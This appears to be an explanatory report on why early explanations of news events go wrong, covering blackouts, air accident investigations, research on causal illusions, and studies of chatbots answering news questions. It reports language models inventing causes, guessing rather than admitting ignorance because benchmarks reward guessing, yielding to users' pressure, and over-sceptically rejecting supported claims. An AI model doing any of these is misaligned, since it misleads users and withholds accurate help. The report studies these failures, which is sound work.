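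The claim that renewables caused the blackout was wrong, but they did contribute to it. The panel's factors include the way renewable plants handled reactive power, as well as the poor performance of conventional plants. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said that the problem was voltage control and not renewables. Science Feedback gives renewables "at most, a very minor part", which is a stronger claim than the panel's slides support, since they do not rank the factors. Spain had run on large amounts of solar power on many other days without a blackout, so solar power alone cannot explain why the grid failed that day.

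### Facts after a month, causes after a year

Air accident investigators also separate what happened from why, on an international timetable. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind the rules of civil aviation, the country leading an investigation should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and a final report within 12 months if possible. If the final report takes longer, the country should issue an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

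A final report has separate parts for facts, analysis and conclusions. A preliminary report normally contains only facts, such as the flight's path, the state of the wreckage and what the recorders captured. After a month, investigators may know exactly what a part did without having tested why or ruled out other explanations. Naming a cause at that stage would mean publishing a conclusion before the analysis, and rules restrict what investigators may say in public in the meantime.

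On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. A month later, the US National Transportation Safety Board established in its preliminary report that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place had been missing. That explained how the panel came off, but not how the airliner had left the factory without the bolts. In June 2025, more than 17 months after the accident, the board attributed it to Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight for removing and refitting parts.

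An assistant answering in March 2024 could therefore have said with confidence that the bolts were missing, but should have said that the reason was not yet known. The same applies to any crash for which investigators have published only a preliminary report.

### Why nobody has a single error rate

Smaller claims are settled much faster than the causes of blackouts and crashes. In *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media by Looking at Conversational Threads* (2016), Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues studied 330 Twitter conversations about rumours from nine news events, including the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. True rumours typically took about two hours to resolve, and false ones about fourteen. Until a rumour was resolved, users tended to support it whether or not it later proved true. News organisations generally posted statements that looked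 certain and well supported, but these often turned out to be unverified and gave rise to false rumours.

Because true claims are resolved faster than false ones, a claim can become less credible the longer it stays unresolved. Suppose half of all early claims are true, and the number still unresolved halves every two hours for true claims and every fourteen hours for false ones. After six hours, 12.5% of the true claims would still be unresolved, compared with about 74% of the false ones. A claim still unresolved at that point would have about a 14% chance of being true, down from 50% at the start.

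The half-and-half split is invented. The reasoning applies only to claims that people can check quickly, such as whether police have made an arrest. Nobody could have confirmed within six hours that voltage control had failed in Spain, so the lack of confirmation that evening was not evidence against that explanation.

These timings don't give an error rate either. The researchers studied rumours that journalists had chosen, so the proportion that proved false depends partly on what those journalists found worth following. Counting wrong first explanations across all news events would be harder still, because somebody would have to decide which explanation came first. The result for the Iberian blackout would depend on that choice. The forged von der Leyen quotation was entirely false. Sánchez's first statement named no cause, so it could not be wrong about one. REN's genuine statement was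 right but incomplete.

There is no dependable overall figure for how often first reports of suspects, motives and casualty numbers are corrected, and each type of report would need its own. An early death toll may be accurate when officials announce it and still rise for days as rescuers find more victims. The police can usually establish whether they named the wrong suspect. Officials may never make a finding on motive, so a count of corrections would miss some wrong explanations.

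### First explanations that held up

Shortly before noon on 4 July 2025, less than ten weeks after the Iberian blackout, the power failed in large parts of the Czech Republic, including areas of Prague. This time the first official explanation was right. According to DW, the Czech grid operator ČEPS blamed a fallen power line soon after the first reports. *Czech Republic Hit by Major Power Outage Triggered by Fallen Cable* (Lopatka and Dvorakova, 2025) quotes the industry ministry giving the same cause and ruling out a cyberattack. An assistant that replied "the cause is still unknown" that evening would have withheld the most useful fact established by then.

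ENTSO-E's *Power system incident in Czech Republic* (2025), also published that day, cited preliminary information from ČEPS that a falling conductor had "likely initiated" the incident. This more careful wording held up better than the ministry's plain statement of cause. Six days later, Expats.cz's *More details emerge on Czech blackout, but questions remain* (2025) reported that, according to the head of ČEPS, several failures had coincided and nobody yet knew why. oEnergetice.cz's *International experts confirm ČEPS analysis* reports that by the end of the year, ČEPS had traced the broken cable to an earlier faulty repair.

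The European panel's final report came out on 26 June 2026, almost a year after the failure. Grid operators plan for the loss of any one major component, so a single broken wire should not black out a region. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes what else went wrong. A couple of minutes after the line failed, generation in one part of the system dropped unexpectedly. Other lines overloaded, and one of them, a 220-kilovolt line, disconnected. The affected area then lost its remaining connections to the wider grid and collapsed, because it had far too little generation for its demand. ČEPS had correctly identified the fallen cable as the trigger within hours, but explaining why so many people lost power took much longer.

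Britain had a similar experience with a large power cut in August 2019. By 8:30 the next morning, National Grid ESO's *Power Cut Statement* had identified the almost simultaneous loss of two large generators, one gas-fired and one an offshore wind farm. The operator called this the root cause but admitted that it did not know why the generators had failed. Science Feedback's later account starts one step earlier, with lightning striking a transmission line, so the operator was right about the generators but called their loss the root cause too soon.

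A few power cuts can't establish a general rule, but the early statements that held up were based on evidence somebody had seen directly or read from an instrument. A repair crew can find a broken conductor, and grid operators record when generators disconnect and how much power is lost. Sánchez's figure of 15 gigawatts came from the grid operator's data, and he didn't claim that it explained the blackout. Moreno, by contrast, started with the size of the blackout and reasoned back to a cyberattack as the kind of event that might have caused it.

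How much to trust an explanation also depends on who gives it and what they stand to lose. ČEPS said the cause was a fault on its own network, and such an admission deserves more trust than a statement that clears the speaker. For that reason, Red Eléctrica's defence of its own planning in June 2025 and the government's criticism of Red Eléctrica both needed outside confirmation. Such statements can still be true. The organisation responsible for a system often has the best data on it, and its interests matter less the more closely its explanation follows that data.

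Even the company responsible for a failure can explain it wrongly at first. In August 2011, a power failure in Dublin disrupted data centres belonging to Amazon and Microsoft, and the local power company initially blamed lightning. Both customers repeated this in their updates, so three large companies appeared to agree, although all the information came from one of them. Data Center Knowledge reports that the power company withdrew the explanation after readers and other media outlets questioned it. A transformer had failed, and the company was still investigating why.

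## Why do people and language models supply causes without evidence?

The outlets that blamed the weather for the Iberian blackout relied on a statement falsely attributed to Portugal's grid operator. But people also infer false causes without being misled. Psychologists can produce this error in a laboratory just by showing people a series of patient records. They call it the illusion of causality, the belief that one thing causes another when the data show no connection. Language models make similar mistakes with similar records, though perhaps for different reasons.

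### The days that nobody asks about

Suppose someone suspects that worrying economic news makes share prices fall, and keeps a record for 100 trading days. The counts are invented.

| | Market fell | Market did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Worrying news that morning | 40 | 40 |
| No worrying news | 10 | 10 |

The market fell on 40 of the 80 days with worrying news, which is 50%, and on 10 of the 20 days without it, which is also 50%. The usual measure of the connection, written Δp, is the difference between the two rates:

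Δp = 40/80 − 10/20 = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

A positive Δp would mean that falls were more common after worrying news, and a negative Δp would mean that they were less common. If Δp were zero, the morning's news would not have helped anyone predict whether there would be a fall that afternoon.

Yet worrying news came before forty of the fifty falls, so someone looking back at them will find a plausible cause four times out of five. The forty days when the news was bad and the market didn't fall matter just as much, but people rarely ask why it didn't.

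Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, review twenty years of their own experiments with the contingency judgment task, which tests how well people read such a record. In a typical version, participants play a doctor and see 20 to 100 patients one at a time, learning whether each took a drug and whether each recovered. They then rate the drug from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). When patients recover equally often with and without the drug, the correct rating is 0, but participants often give a higher one.

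*Causal Illusions in the Service of Political Attitudes* notes that in many experiments, people's judgments follow real changes in how much the outcome depends on the supposed cause. But they go wrong in predictable conditions, such as when the outcome is common. If patients recover equally often with and without a drug, people rate the drug more highly when 75% of patients recover than when 25% do. *Causal illusions in children when the outcome is frequent* gives the example of a football fan who always watches from the same "lucky armchair", which will seem to work if the team usually wins.

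A frequent cause has a similar effect, because it gives people more chances to see the cause and the outcome together. The illusion is strongest when both are frequent, as worrying news and small market falls are.

The rating scale exaggerates the problem somewhat. The right answer is 0, the bottom of the scale, so participants who are unsure or careless can only err upwards, and the average will be above 0 even if nobody has an illusion. The comparisons between frequent and rare outcomes are better evidence, because carelessness should affect both groups equally.

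Matute and colleagues think that the human mind evolved to infer causes from coincidences, and that neither intelligence nor personality protects people from this causal illusion. *Reducing the causal illusion* suggests that causal thinking is so useful that people overuse it.

### Knowing how it ended

People who ask why something happened already know that it did, and this changes how they see the events before it. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff had people read about unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how the events had ended, sometimes falsely, and asked everyone how likely each possible ending had been, given the background. People rated an ending as likelier when they had been told it occurred, even if it hadn't. The ending they were given also changed which background facts they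 saw as relevant. Most were unaware of the effect and overestimated how much they would have known without being told.

Explaining an event can make it seem more likely, even after people learn that it was invented. In *Social Explanation and Social Expectation*, Lee Ross and colleagues (1977) gave people case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain something that supposedly happened later in a patient's life, such as a suicide. The researchers then revealed that they had made the event up. Participants still rated the event as more likely than people who had not explained it did, because the connection they had worked out between the history and the event still seemed real. The same happened when participants knew from the start that the event was hypothetical.

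In *On the Social Psychology of the Stock Market* (1987), Paul Andreassen had people trade in a simulated market and gave some of them news stories that explained the price changes. Traders without the stories tended to buy after falls and sell after rises, as though they expected prices to swing back. Traders with the stories did this less, so an explanation seems to have made a move look more lasting. It is risky to assume that an explained move will last, since Dehkordi and colleagues found that the moves their model could explain were no more lasting than the others.

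These experiments help explain narrative bias, the tendency to join events into a story of cause and effect that the evidence does not support. Even without new evidence about the cause, once people know the ending, the facts that fit it stand out, and putting those facts into a story makes the ending seem to follow from them.

### The same task for language models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave the contingency task to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They generated 1,000 sets of patient records in which Δp was always zero, and presented each set as a written list. In the set they print in full, 13 of the 26 patients who took the medicine recovered, as did 3 of the 6 who did not take it. They told each model to act as a doctor or medical researcher and reply with only a number from 0 to 100.

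The average ratings were 75.7 for GPT-4o mini, 40.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In an earlier, longer paper with the same main title, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) report that in a single run Gemini gave the treatment the correct rating of 0 in 28.5% of cases and Claude in 12.1%, while GPT-4o mini never did.

Medical knowledge can't explain the result. Some of the treatments were real, such as paracetamol for fever, and because paracetamol works, a model could reasonably rate it above 0 whatever a short list of patients shows. But the models gave similar or slightly higher ratings to invented drugs and to drugs called only "medicine A".

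Other features of the test make it hard to say how strong the illusion was:

- The instructions described 50 as "quite effective", and the scale had no place for "the records don't settle it".
- The models had to answer without showing any working, which left them little room to count up to a hundred patients.
- Every treatment was ineffective on the evidence given, so nobody knows whether the models would have rated an effective one higher.
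- No people took the same version of the test, so it can't show whether the models did better or worse than people.

The 2024 paper also includes a test on superstitions. The models read a superstition, such as that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, and then two testimonies that undermined it. In one, the bad luck came before the mirror broke, and in the other it had a more ordinary explanation. When asked how likely the outcome was given the supposed cause, GPT-4o mini gave an average of 57 out of 100, Claude 27 and Gemini 14. The researchers treat any answer above 0 as an illusion, which is too strict, because people who break mirrors sometimes have bad luck anyway.

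All three models date from 2024, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the contingency task on models from 2026. A current assistant that can run code could easily calculate Δp from the four counts. But someone who asks about today's news doesn't supply those counts, and for a one-off event such as a blackout they may not exist. Tests in which the evidence is thin or ambiguous are therefore more relevant to news, and researchers have run several on newer models.

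### Turning coincidences into headlines

The website Spurious Correlations collects pairs of things that have risen and fallen together by chance, such as films starring Will Smith and electricity generated in Kosovo. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024) asked the same three models to write a catchy headline, as a journalist would, for each of 100 research-style summaries of such pairs. Three of the researchers then judged whether each headline implied that one thing caused the other or only described a link. They counted hedged versions, such as "may be driving up", as causal.

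Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 summaries. GPT-4o mini wrote causal headlines for 35.4% of them, Gemini for 28.9% and Claude for 17.5%. An earlier study they cite found similar exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people. The rates changed only moderately when the models had to write as a senior researcher instead, and Claude's fell to 12.9%.

Some summaries stated that correlation does not imply causation, but this did not make GPT-4o mini more careful. It wrote causal headlines slightly more often for those summaries than for ones that used causal language.

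A model may write a causal headline without mistaking a coincidence for a cause. The summaries were jokey, the instructions asked for something catchy, and "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power" is a pun that few readers would believe. Readers would be more likely to take a headline about a real market fall literally.

The 2024 study of UFOs and innovation also tested sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. In a second version of the instructions, the user said that an experiment had uncovered an unexpected causal relationship. All three models then wrote more causal headlines. The increase was largest for GPT-4o mini, at 17%, although the researchers do not specify whether they mean percentage points. Even with the false claim in its instructions, Claude wrote causal headlines at a lower rate than the other two models did without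 it.

A why-question likewise takes a cause for granted while asking for something else.

### Thin evidence and newer models

A series of random numbers has no rule behind it, so the right explanation is that it is random. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025) reports that when researchers asked five models to explain such series, the models called them random only 12.8% of the time on average. When the instructions allowed for that answer, the figure rose to 75.8%. One model went from 0% to 86%, while another reached only 30%.

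The models could often recognise randomness, then, but rarely gave it as an answer until the instructions made clear that they could. A question like "Why did the market fall 0.6% today?" doesn't include that instruction.

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, compared how people and nine models judged events that might or might not be connected. In one story, a burst of emails comes before a decision about a promotion, and a coworker may have influenced the decision. In the other, prices rise after a visit by the business owners who set them. People and models rated the connection from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain". People's ratings averaged 4.34 and the nine models' averaged 5.37. GPT-5.2, the newest model, averaged 6.24.

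When the researchers then changed the evidence so that the promotion decision came before the emails, and the pricing decisions before the visits, GPT-5.2's average rating fell to 2.55. When records confirmed that the events were connected, it rose to 6.98. The ratings clearly depended on the quality of the evidence, but the suggestive version alone moved the average three-quarters of the way from "uncertain" to the rating GPT-5.2 gave when records confirmed the connection.

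With only two stories, the exact averages don't mean much. Readers may also reasonably suspect that a story wouldn't mention the emails unless they mattered. But the human participants read the same stories and stayed much closer to the middle. Newer models were not generally more careful, since the much older GPT-3.5 averaged 4.44. Asking the models to reason step by step helped, but their average was still 11% above the human average.

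In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of unusual days, which is closer to the question about the market's bad day. They used phone and sensor records from three studies of US college students, and picked out days when a student had moved, slept or felt differently from usual. Three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano, produced 14,922 explanations of those days. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked each explanation for 16 kinds of overreach, meaning claims that went beyond the records.

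Unsupported causes were the most common type of problem. When the models had few restrictions, the judge found them in 30% to 39% of the checks it made for them, depending on the group of students. The models usually described the unusual day correctly and kept events in the right order, but then attributed the day to stress, tiredness or social withdrawal. The test measured whether the records supported the explanation. Nobody knew the true reasons, so some of those guesses may have been right.

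Giving the models more information did not reliably reduce overreach. Overreach fell with more context in two of the three groups but hardly changed in the third, which had the most detail about students' courses and schedules. GPT-5-nano's overreach rose slightly in all three groups. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the risk is highest when the evidence is rich enough to suggest a story but too weak to establish it.

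A search about a market fall returns similar evidence. An assistant that reads ten articles instead of two has more facts but also more possible causes.

Telling the models to stay within the data and to admit what was missing cut overreach by 37% to 42% across the three groups. The effect was much larger for GPT-5-nano, at around 60%, than for Qwen, at 6% to 18%. These figures depend on an automated judge, and the judgments are not clear-cut. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 explanations and agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation overreached at all.

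### Where the habit may come from

A language model learns to write by predicting text that people have written, and people mostly write about events that somebody has explained. Baker and colleagues found that US journalists have offered a reason for about nine in ten large market moves since 1980. An encyclopedia article about a blackout normally gives its cause, and few people write about days without one. A model trained on such text should therefore learn to follow a description of an event with a reason for it.

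This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because none of these experiments varied the models' training text, which would be the obvious test. Models also differed greatly in the contingency task, even though developers draw on much of the same public writing, which suggests that training text isn't the whole explanation.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model can learn to make things up even from text that contains no errors. Their main example is birthdays. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but nothing about a person's name reveals when they were born. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. The cause of a particular blackout is a little like a birthday. Knowing about other blackouts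 narrows the possibilities but doesn't reveal what happened in this one.

*Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence that models rely on the order in which a story mentions events. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B on short stories that stated plainly what caused what, such as one in which an art exhibition led to a wine tasting, which led to a charity fundraiser. The models did well when the story mentioned each cause before its effect, but when it began with the fundraiser and worked backwards, they often took the event mentioned earlier to be the cause.

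The models also relied on what usually causes what. In another story, a stressful job led to lack of sleep, which unexpectedly made a woman happier. When asked whether the job led to her happiness, a model tended to ignore the story and answer from general knowledge that stress does not make people happy. Both errors largely disappeared when the researchers had the model list all the causal links in the story and then answer from that list. When they gave the model the story again along with its list, the errors caused by the order in which events were told came back.

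Breaking news has both of these traps. News reports often begin with the outcome and give the background later, so the order of the sentences is a poor guide to the order of events. And when a blackout begins in an unusual way, as the Iberian one did with excess voltage, familiar causes will mislead.

The wording of the request also matters, probably more than anything else researchers have tested. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models statistics that suggested a cause without establishing one. For example, firms that had adopted AI had cut labour costs by 15%, but they may have differed from other firms in size or industry. Half the requests asked for a logical examination of cause and effect, and half asked for advice on a management decision. Okumura counted an answer as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation.

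| Model | Asked to examine the evidence | Asked for advice | Asked for advice, then to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The high figures in the first column are unsurprising because the request mentioned causal relationships, but the drop in the second column is harder to dismiss. Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge the evidence. There, 34 of 40 answers were cautious, compared with only 1 of 200 in the other five scenarios, where the user wanted help with a proposal or a plan. When Okumura then asked the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", most of them identified the problem.

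The models evidently could identify the weaknesses but left them out. Okumura suspects that training on human ratings is partly responsible, since raters may prefer answers that give them what they asked for, but the experiment did not test this. The experiment also used Claude Opus 4.7, one of the four models, to score the answers. Okumura checked 50 of the scores by hand and agreed with 90% of them.

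Mai and colleagues found signs of the same thing inside three open models. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each roughly corresponding to an idea. When they reminded the models to consider uncertainty, features connected with weighing evidence and alternative explanations became more active. When they shifted the models' activity in that direction themselves, without the reminder, the models' ratings of the doubtful connections fell by 8% to 25%.

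Someone who asks why the market fell wants a reason, much as Okumura's manager wanted a plan, and an assistant that gives a reason is doing what it was asked to do. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots do far worse on news questions with altered details, which suggests that chatbots often accept other kinds of false premises too.

However, models don't always give in to a user's beliefs. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) gave five models causal claims to assess and then put pressure on them. When the user argued for a flawed claim, most of the models almost never changed their answer. When the user only expressed doubt and told the model to think again, some models gave up many of their correct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up 75% of them, and GPT-5.2 gave up 13%. In the summary, Chang attributes these reversals to social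 pressure, but the detailed results show that the user's doubt caused them.

A model may therefore resist a causal claim when asked to judge it, but accept one contained in a request for something else. Chang's result also casts some doubt on the recovery that Okumura found. Caution was the right response in all of Okumura's scenarios, so a model that backs down whenever someone asks it to reconsider would have scored as well as one with good judgment.

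### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Developers test their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, and usually publish the scores. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues argue that this grading teaches models to guess.

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model has to name the cause of a blackout, and its best candidate has a 30% chance of being right. Naming that cause scores 0.3 points on average, while admitting that it doesn't know scores 0. Guessing has the higher average score even when the chance is 1%. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty, and a developer who selects models by their scores will keep the one that guesses.

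Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" may score below an answer rated fair despite containing invented facts. Search helps a model find more answers, but when it finds no clear answer, guessing still scores better than saying "I don't know". The researchers propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question.

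The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only what the tests reward. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under different grading to see whether it guessed less. Three of the four work at OpenAI, and blaming tests the whole field shares is convenient for a developer, which can choose what to reward in its own training.

The argument also needs some adjustment for breaking news, because in Kalai and colleagues' examples a right answer exists and the model lacks the information to give it. If nobody has found the cause of a blackout, "nobody knows yet" is the right answer, and it could get full marks even on a simple right-or-wrong test. But people who write tests prefer questions with a settled answer, as Suzgun and colleagues did, so a model can do well on thousands of questions without being tested on one where naming a cause is a mistake.

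### When a guess is worth making

There is a good case for letting assistants guess at causes. Models learn a lot from scientific and technical writing, which is full of causal claims by people who understood the subject. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) cites tests by Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-4 did much better than chance at identifying which of two things caused the other. An engineer called to a blackout also begins with the faults that most often cause one. An assistant that refused to use such knowledge would be less accurate and less helpful.

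Models can also be too sceptical. Chang gave five models 50 causal claims that the evidence supported. Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, GPT-5.2 10% and GPT-4 Turbo none. The two Claude models were almost perfect at rejecting false claims, so a test with only false claims, like the contingency task, would have made them look excellent. On harder questions about what would have happened in other circumstances, GPT-5.2 answered "conditional", meaning that there was not enough information to decide, 92% of the time. The older GPT-4 Turbo did better.

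Whether an assistant gives a useful guess or an unsupported cause depends on what it claims. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of large blackouts begin with equipment failure, 30% with a storm and 10% with something else. An assistant can then truthfully say that most large blackouts begin with equipment failure. If it says on that basis alone that a particular blackout did, it will be wrong 40% of the time, and readers will have no way to tell when.

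To move from what usually causes an event to what caused today's, an assistant needs evidence that it would be less likely to find if the cause were something else. A headline from the same morning often fails this test. In the record of 100 trading days, worrying news came before 80% of the falls, but it also came on 80% of the days without a fall. Finding such a headline after a fall therefore doesn't change the probability that the news caused it.

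A fallen power line is evidence of a cause, and so is a price that jumps in the same minute as a central bank's announcement, because neither would be likely if the cause lay elsewhere.

A guess is also more useful when the person can check it. Someone whose lights have gone out can look at the fuse box, and loses only a minute if the suggestion is wrong. But a person who asks why a gunman attacked a building can't test the motive an assistant suggests, and on the first day nobody else can either.

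## What goes wrong when assistants answer from live news?

In most experiments on causal judgment, researchers give the model the evidence. An assistant answering a question about today's news has to find the evidence itself. It must decide whether to search, find the right pages, judge which to believe, combine their information, and write the answer. Since 2025, journalists and researchers have repeatedly audited assistants' answers about news and documented failures at each of these stages.

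### Deciding whether to search

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in a raid on Caracas. Hours later, the technology magazine Wired asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, which is built around web search, said that credible reporting did not support the question's premise and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". It added that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation.

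Wired called such answers "expected behavior" for a model with a knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT Wired tested. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University rejects that explanation in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff had presumably not changed. The Tow Center concludes that ChatGPT decides inconsistently when to search.

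Searching takes time and computing power, so assistants don't do it for every question. An automatic routing system decides when to search, based on signals in the question and its context, and companies don't disclose how it works. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center understands this to mean that something in the wording or context led the system to use less computing power on the question, so the answer may have come from old data. If the system flagged the question because the claim in it seemed so unlikely, the same filter could fail whenever the news is startling, which is when people most want an explanation.

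In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the AI critic Gary Marcus blames the models themselves, which he describes as stuck in the past and bad at handling anything new. ChatGPT gave him the right answer a couple of hours after Wired's test, and he suspects OpenAI's staff had fixed that one error by hand.

Neither Marcus nor the Tow Center could see how ChatGPT produced its answers, and a later correct answer fits both accounts. But the cutoff can't be the whole explanation, because every assistant has one and, according to Marcus, Claude and Google's assistant did not make the mistake. Accurate reports were already online, so the problem was how ChatGPT used the web, whether it failed to search or searched badly. Its answers still varied on 5 January. Republic World (2026) asked four assistants that day whether Donald Trump had captured Maduro, and judged most of the answers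 accurate but ChatGPT's ambiguous.

Someone who asked ChatGPT that first morning why the US had seized Maduro could have come away believing that it hadn't. An assistant should point out when a question rests on a false premise, but this premise was true. Gemini made a similar mistake in mid-2025, when European broadcasters asked it why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. The EBU reports that Gemini called this a misconception and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

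Someone who asks whether the evening train to Lisbon is a good way to reach a meeting gives the routing system no hint that it should check the news, even if a blackout has stopped the trains. A word like "today" would at least provide one. *BlindToChange* (2026) criticises earlier tests for telling the model what to look up or for including words such as "current". Its own test asks eight frontier models direct and indirect questions about real events from after each model's cutoff, to see whether they look for relevant changes without being prompted.

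### Finding the right page

When assistants do search, they are now good at finding published facts. In February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots with 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting, and four scored above 90%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6%, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini 69.0%. When other researchers introduced a comparable test in 2022, the best systems scored about 60%.

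Those were multiple-choice scores, and real users don't supply five possible answers. On one day in April 2026, the researchers asked the chatbots the same questions both ways. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to about 71% without them.

Suzgun and colleagues then had three language models sort all 1,497 wrong answers from the main test by type of error. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it found a page on the same subject with different details and answered from that. For example, the BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant seafarers. A chatbot found an English-language shipping site that put the figure at 10–12%, and answered 10%. When the chatbots found a correct source, they nearly always took the right answer from it. Only 3.3% of the errors came from misreading the right page.

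More than 70% of the errors arose in retrieval, although the model is partly responsible for choosing the search terms and pages. A chatbot asked why the power failed this afternoon could make the same kind of error by finding a thorough article about last year's blackout in the same region and accurately repeating its explanation, which would be wrong for today's outage.

The pages an assistant finds also depend on the language of the question and on publishers' access restrictions. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% compared with 89–91% in the other five languages. For questions in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Some of the gap arose because the BBC's Hindi service covers more local news, which the chatbots did worse on in every language. The BBC also restricts AI companies' access to its site. Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of answers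 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, which may reflect whether each company respects the restrictions more than how good its search is. After a local disaster, the most useful report may be one that an assistant's search ranks too low or cannot open.

Better sources can make assistants much more accurate. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* tested models with summaries of relevant articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The best setup scored 0.90 on a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. But those summaries contained the verdict the model had to reach, and nobody has written such a verdict in the first hours after an event.

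The same limit applies to the results of Suzgun and colleagues, who tested published facts and not questions about why something happened. When the cause of an event is unknown, a more thorough search may only bring back more speculation.

### Questions with a small mistake in them

Suzgun and colleagues also tested chatbots on questions that contained an error. Over four days, they gave each of four chatbots 100 questions about US and Canadian news in which they had altered a detail. For example, one article described the nine victims of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, but the altered question asked who was in the group of six survivors. The options included the article's description of the victims and a choice new to this test, "Insufficient information to answer".

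The four chatbots scored 88–96% on unaltered questions. The table shows their results on the altered ones. The Gemini 3 Pro figures come from Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers.

| Chatbot | Flagged the false premise | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
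| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Random guessing among six options would score about 17%, so GPT-5 did hardly better than chance. Claude flagged 78 of the 100 false premises but answered only 46 questions correctly, so at least 32 times it noticed the mistake and still chose a wrong answer. Gemini did the same at least 25 times. At least 11 times, Grok reached the correct answer without flagging the false premise.

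In part of the paper, the researchers treat declining to answer as the correct response, which would make this a direct test of whether a chatbot holds back when it should. Elsewhere they also give credit for recovering the true facts, so the scores probably mix the two abilities. They call the test a suggestive probe because they wrote the mistakes themselves, and real users may make different ones.

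A later test had a much more encouraging result. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates the reliability of news sites. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was neutral, such as "did this happen?", and the other assumed the story was true, such as "why did this happen?" In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put all 30 questions to the six most used chatbots in the US.

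On average, the chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots rejected the premise, as did Google's AI Overview. Overall, the AI summaries in search engines did worse than the chatbots, and Microsoft Bing's failed more often than they succeeded. Google objected that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links, and that few people ask such questions.

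The models in NPR's test were probably newer, which may explain some of the difference. The false premises were also of a different kind. Fact-checkers had already investigated the stories NPR used, so a chatbot that searched could find the correction, whereas nobody publishes a correction of a detail that one user has misremembered. NPR cites a working paper in which Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues found that AI tools are less accurate when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

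The false premise in a question about why the market moved is more like the misremembered detail. If someone asks why shares fell 0.6% after the inflation figures, a search will find plenty of articles that connect the two, but probably none explaining that the fall was too small to need a cause.

### Five copies of one report

When an assistant decides how far to believe the pages it has found, agreement between them is good evidence only if the reports are independent.

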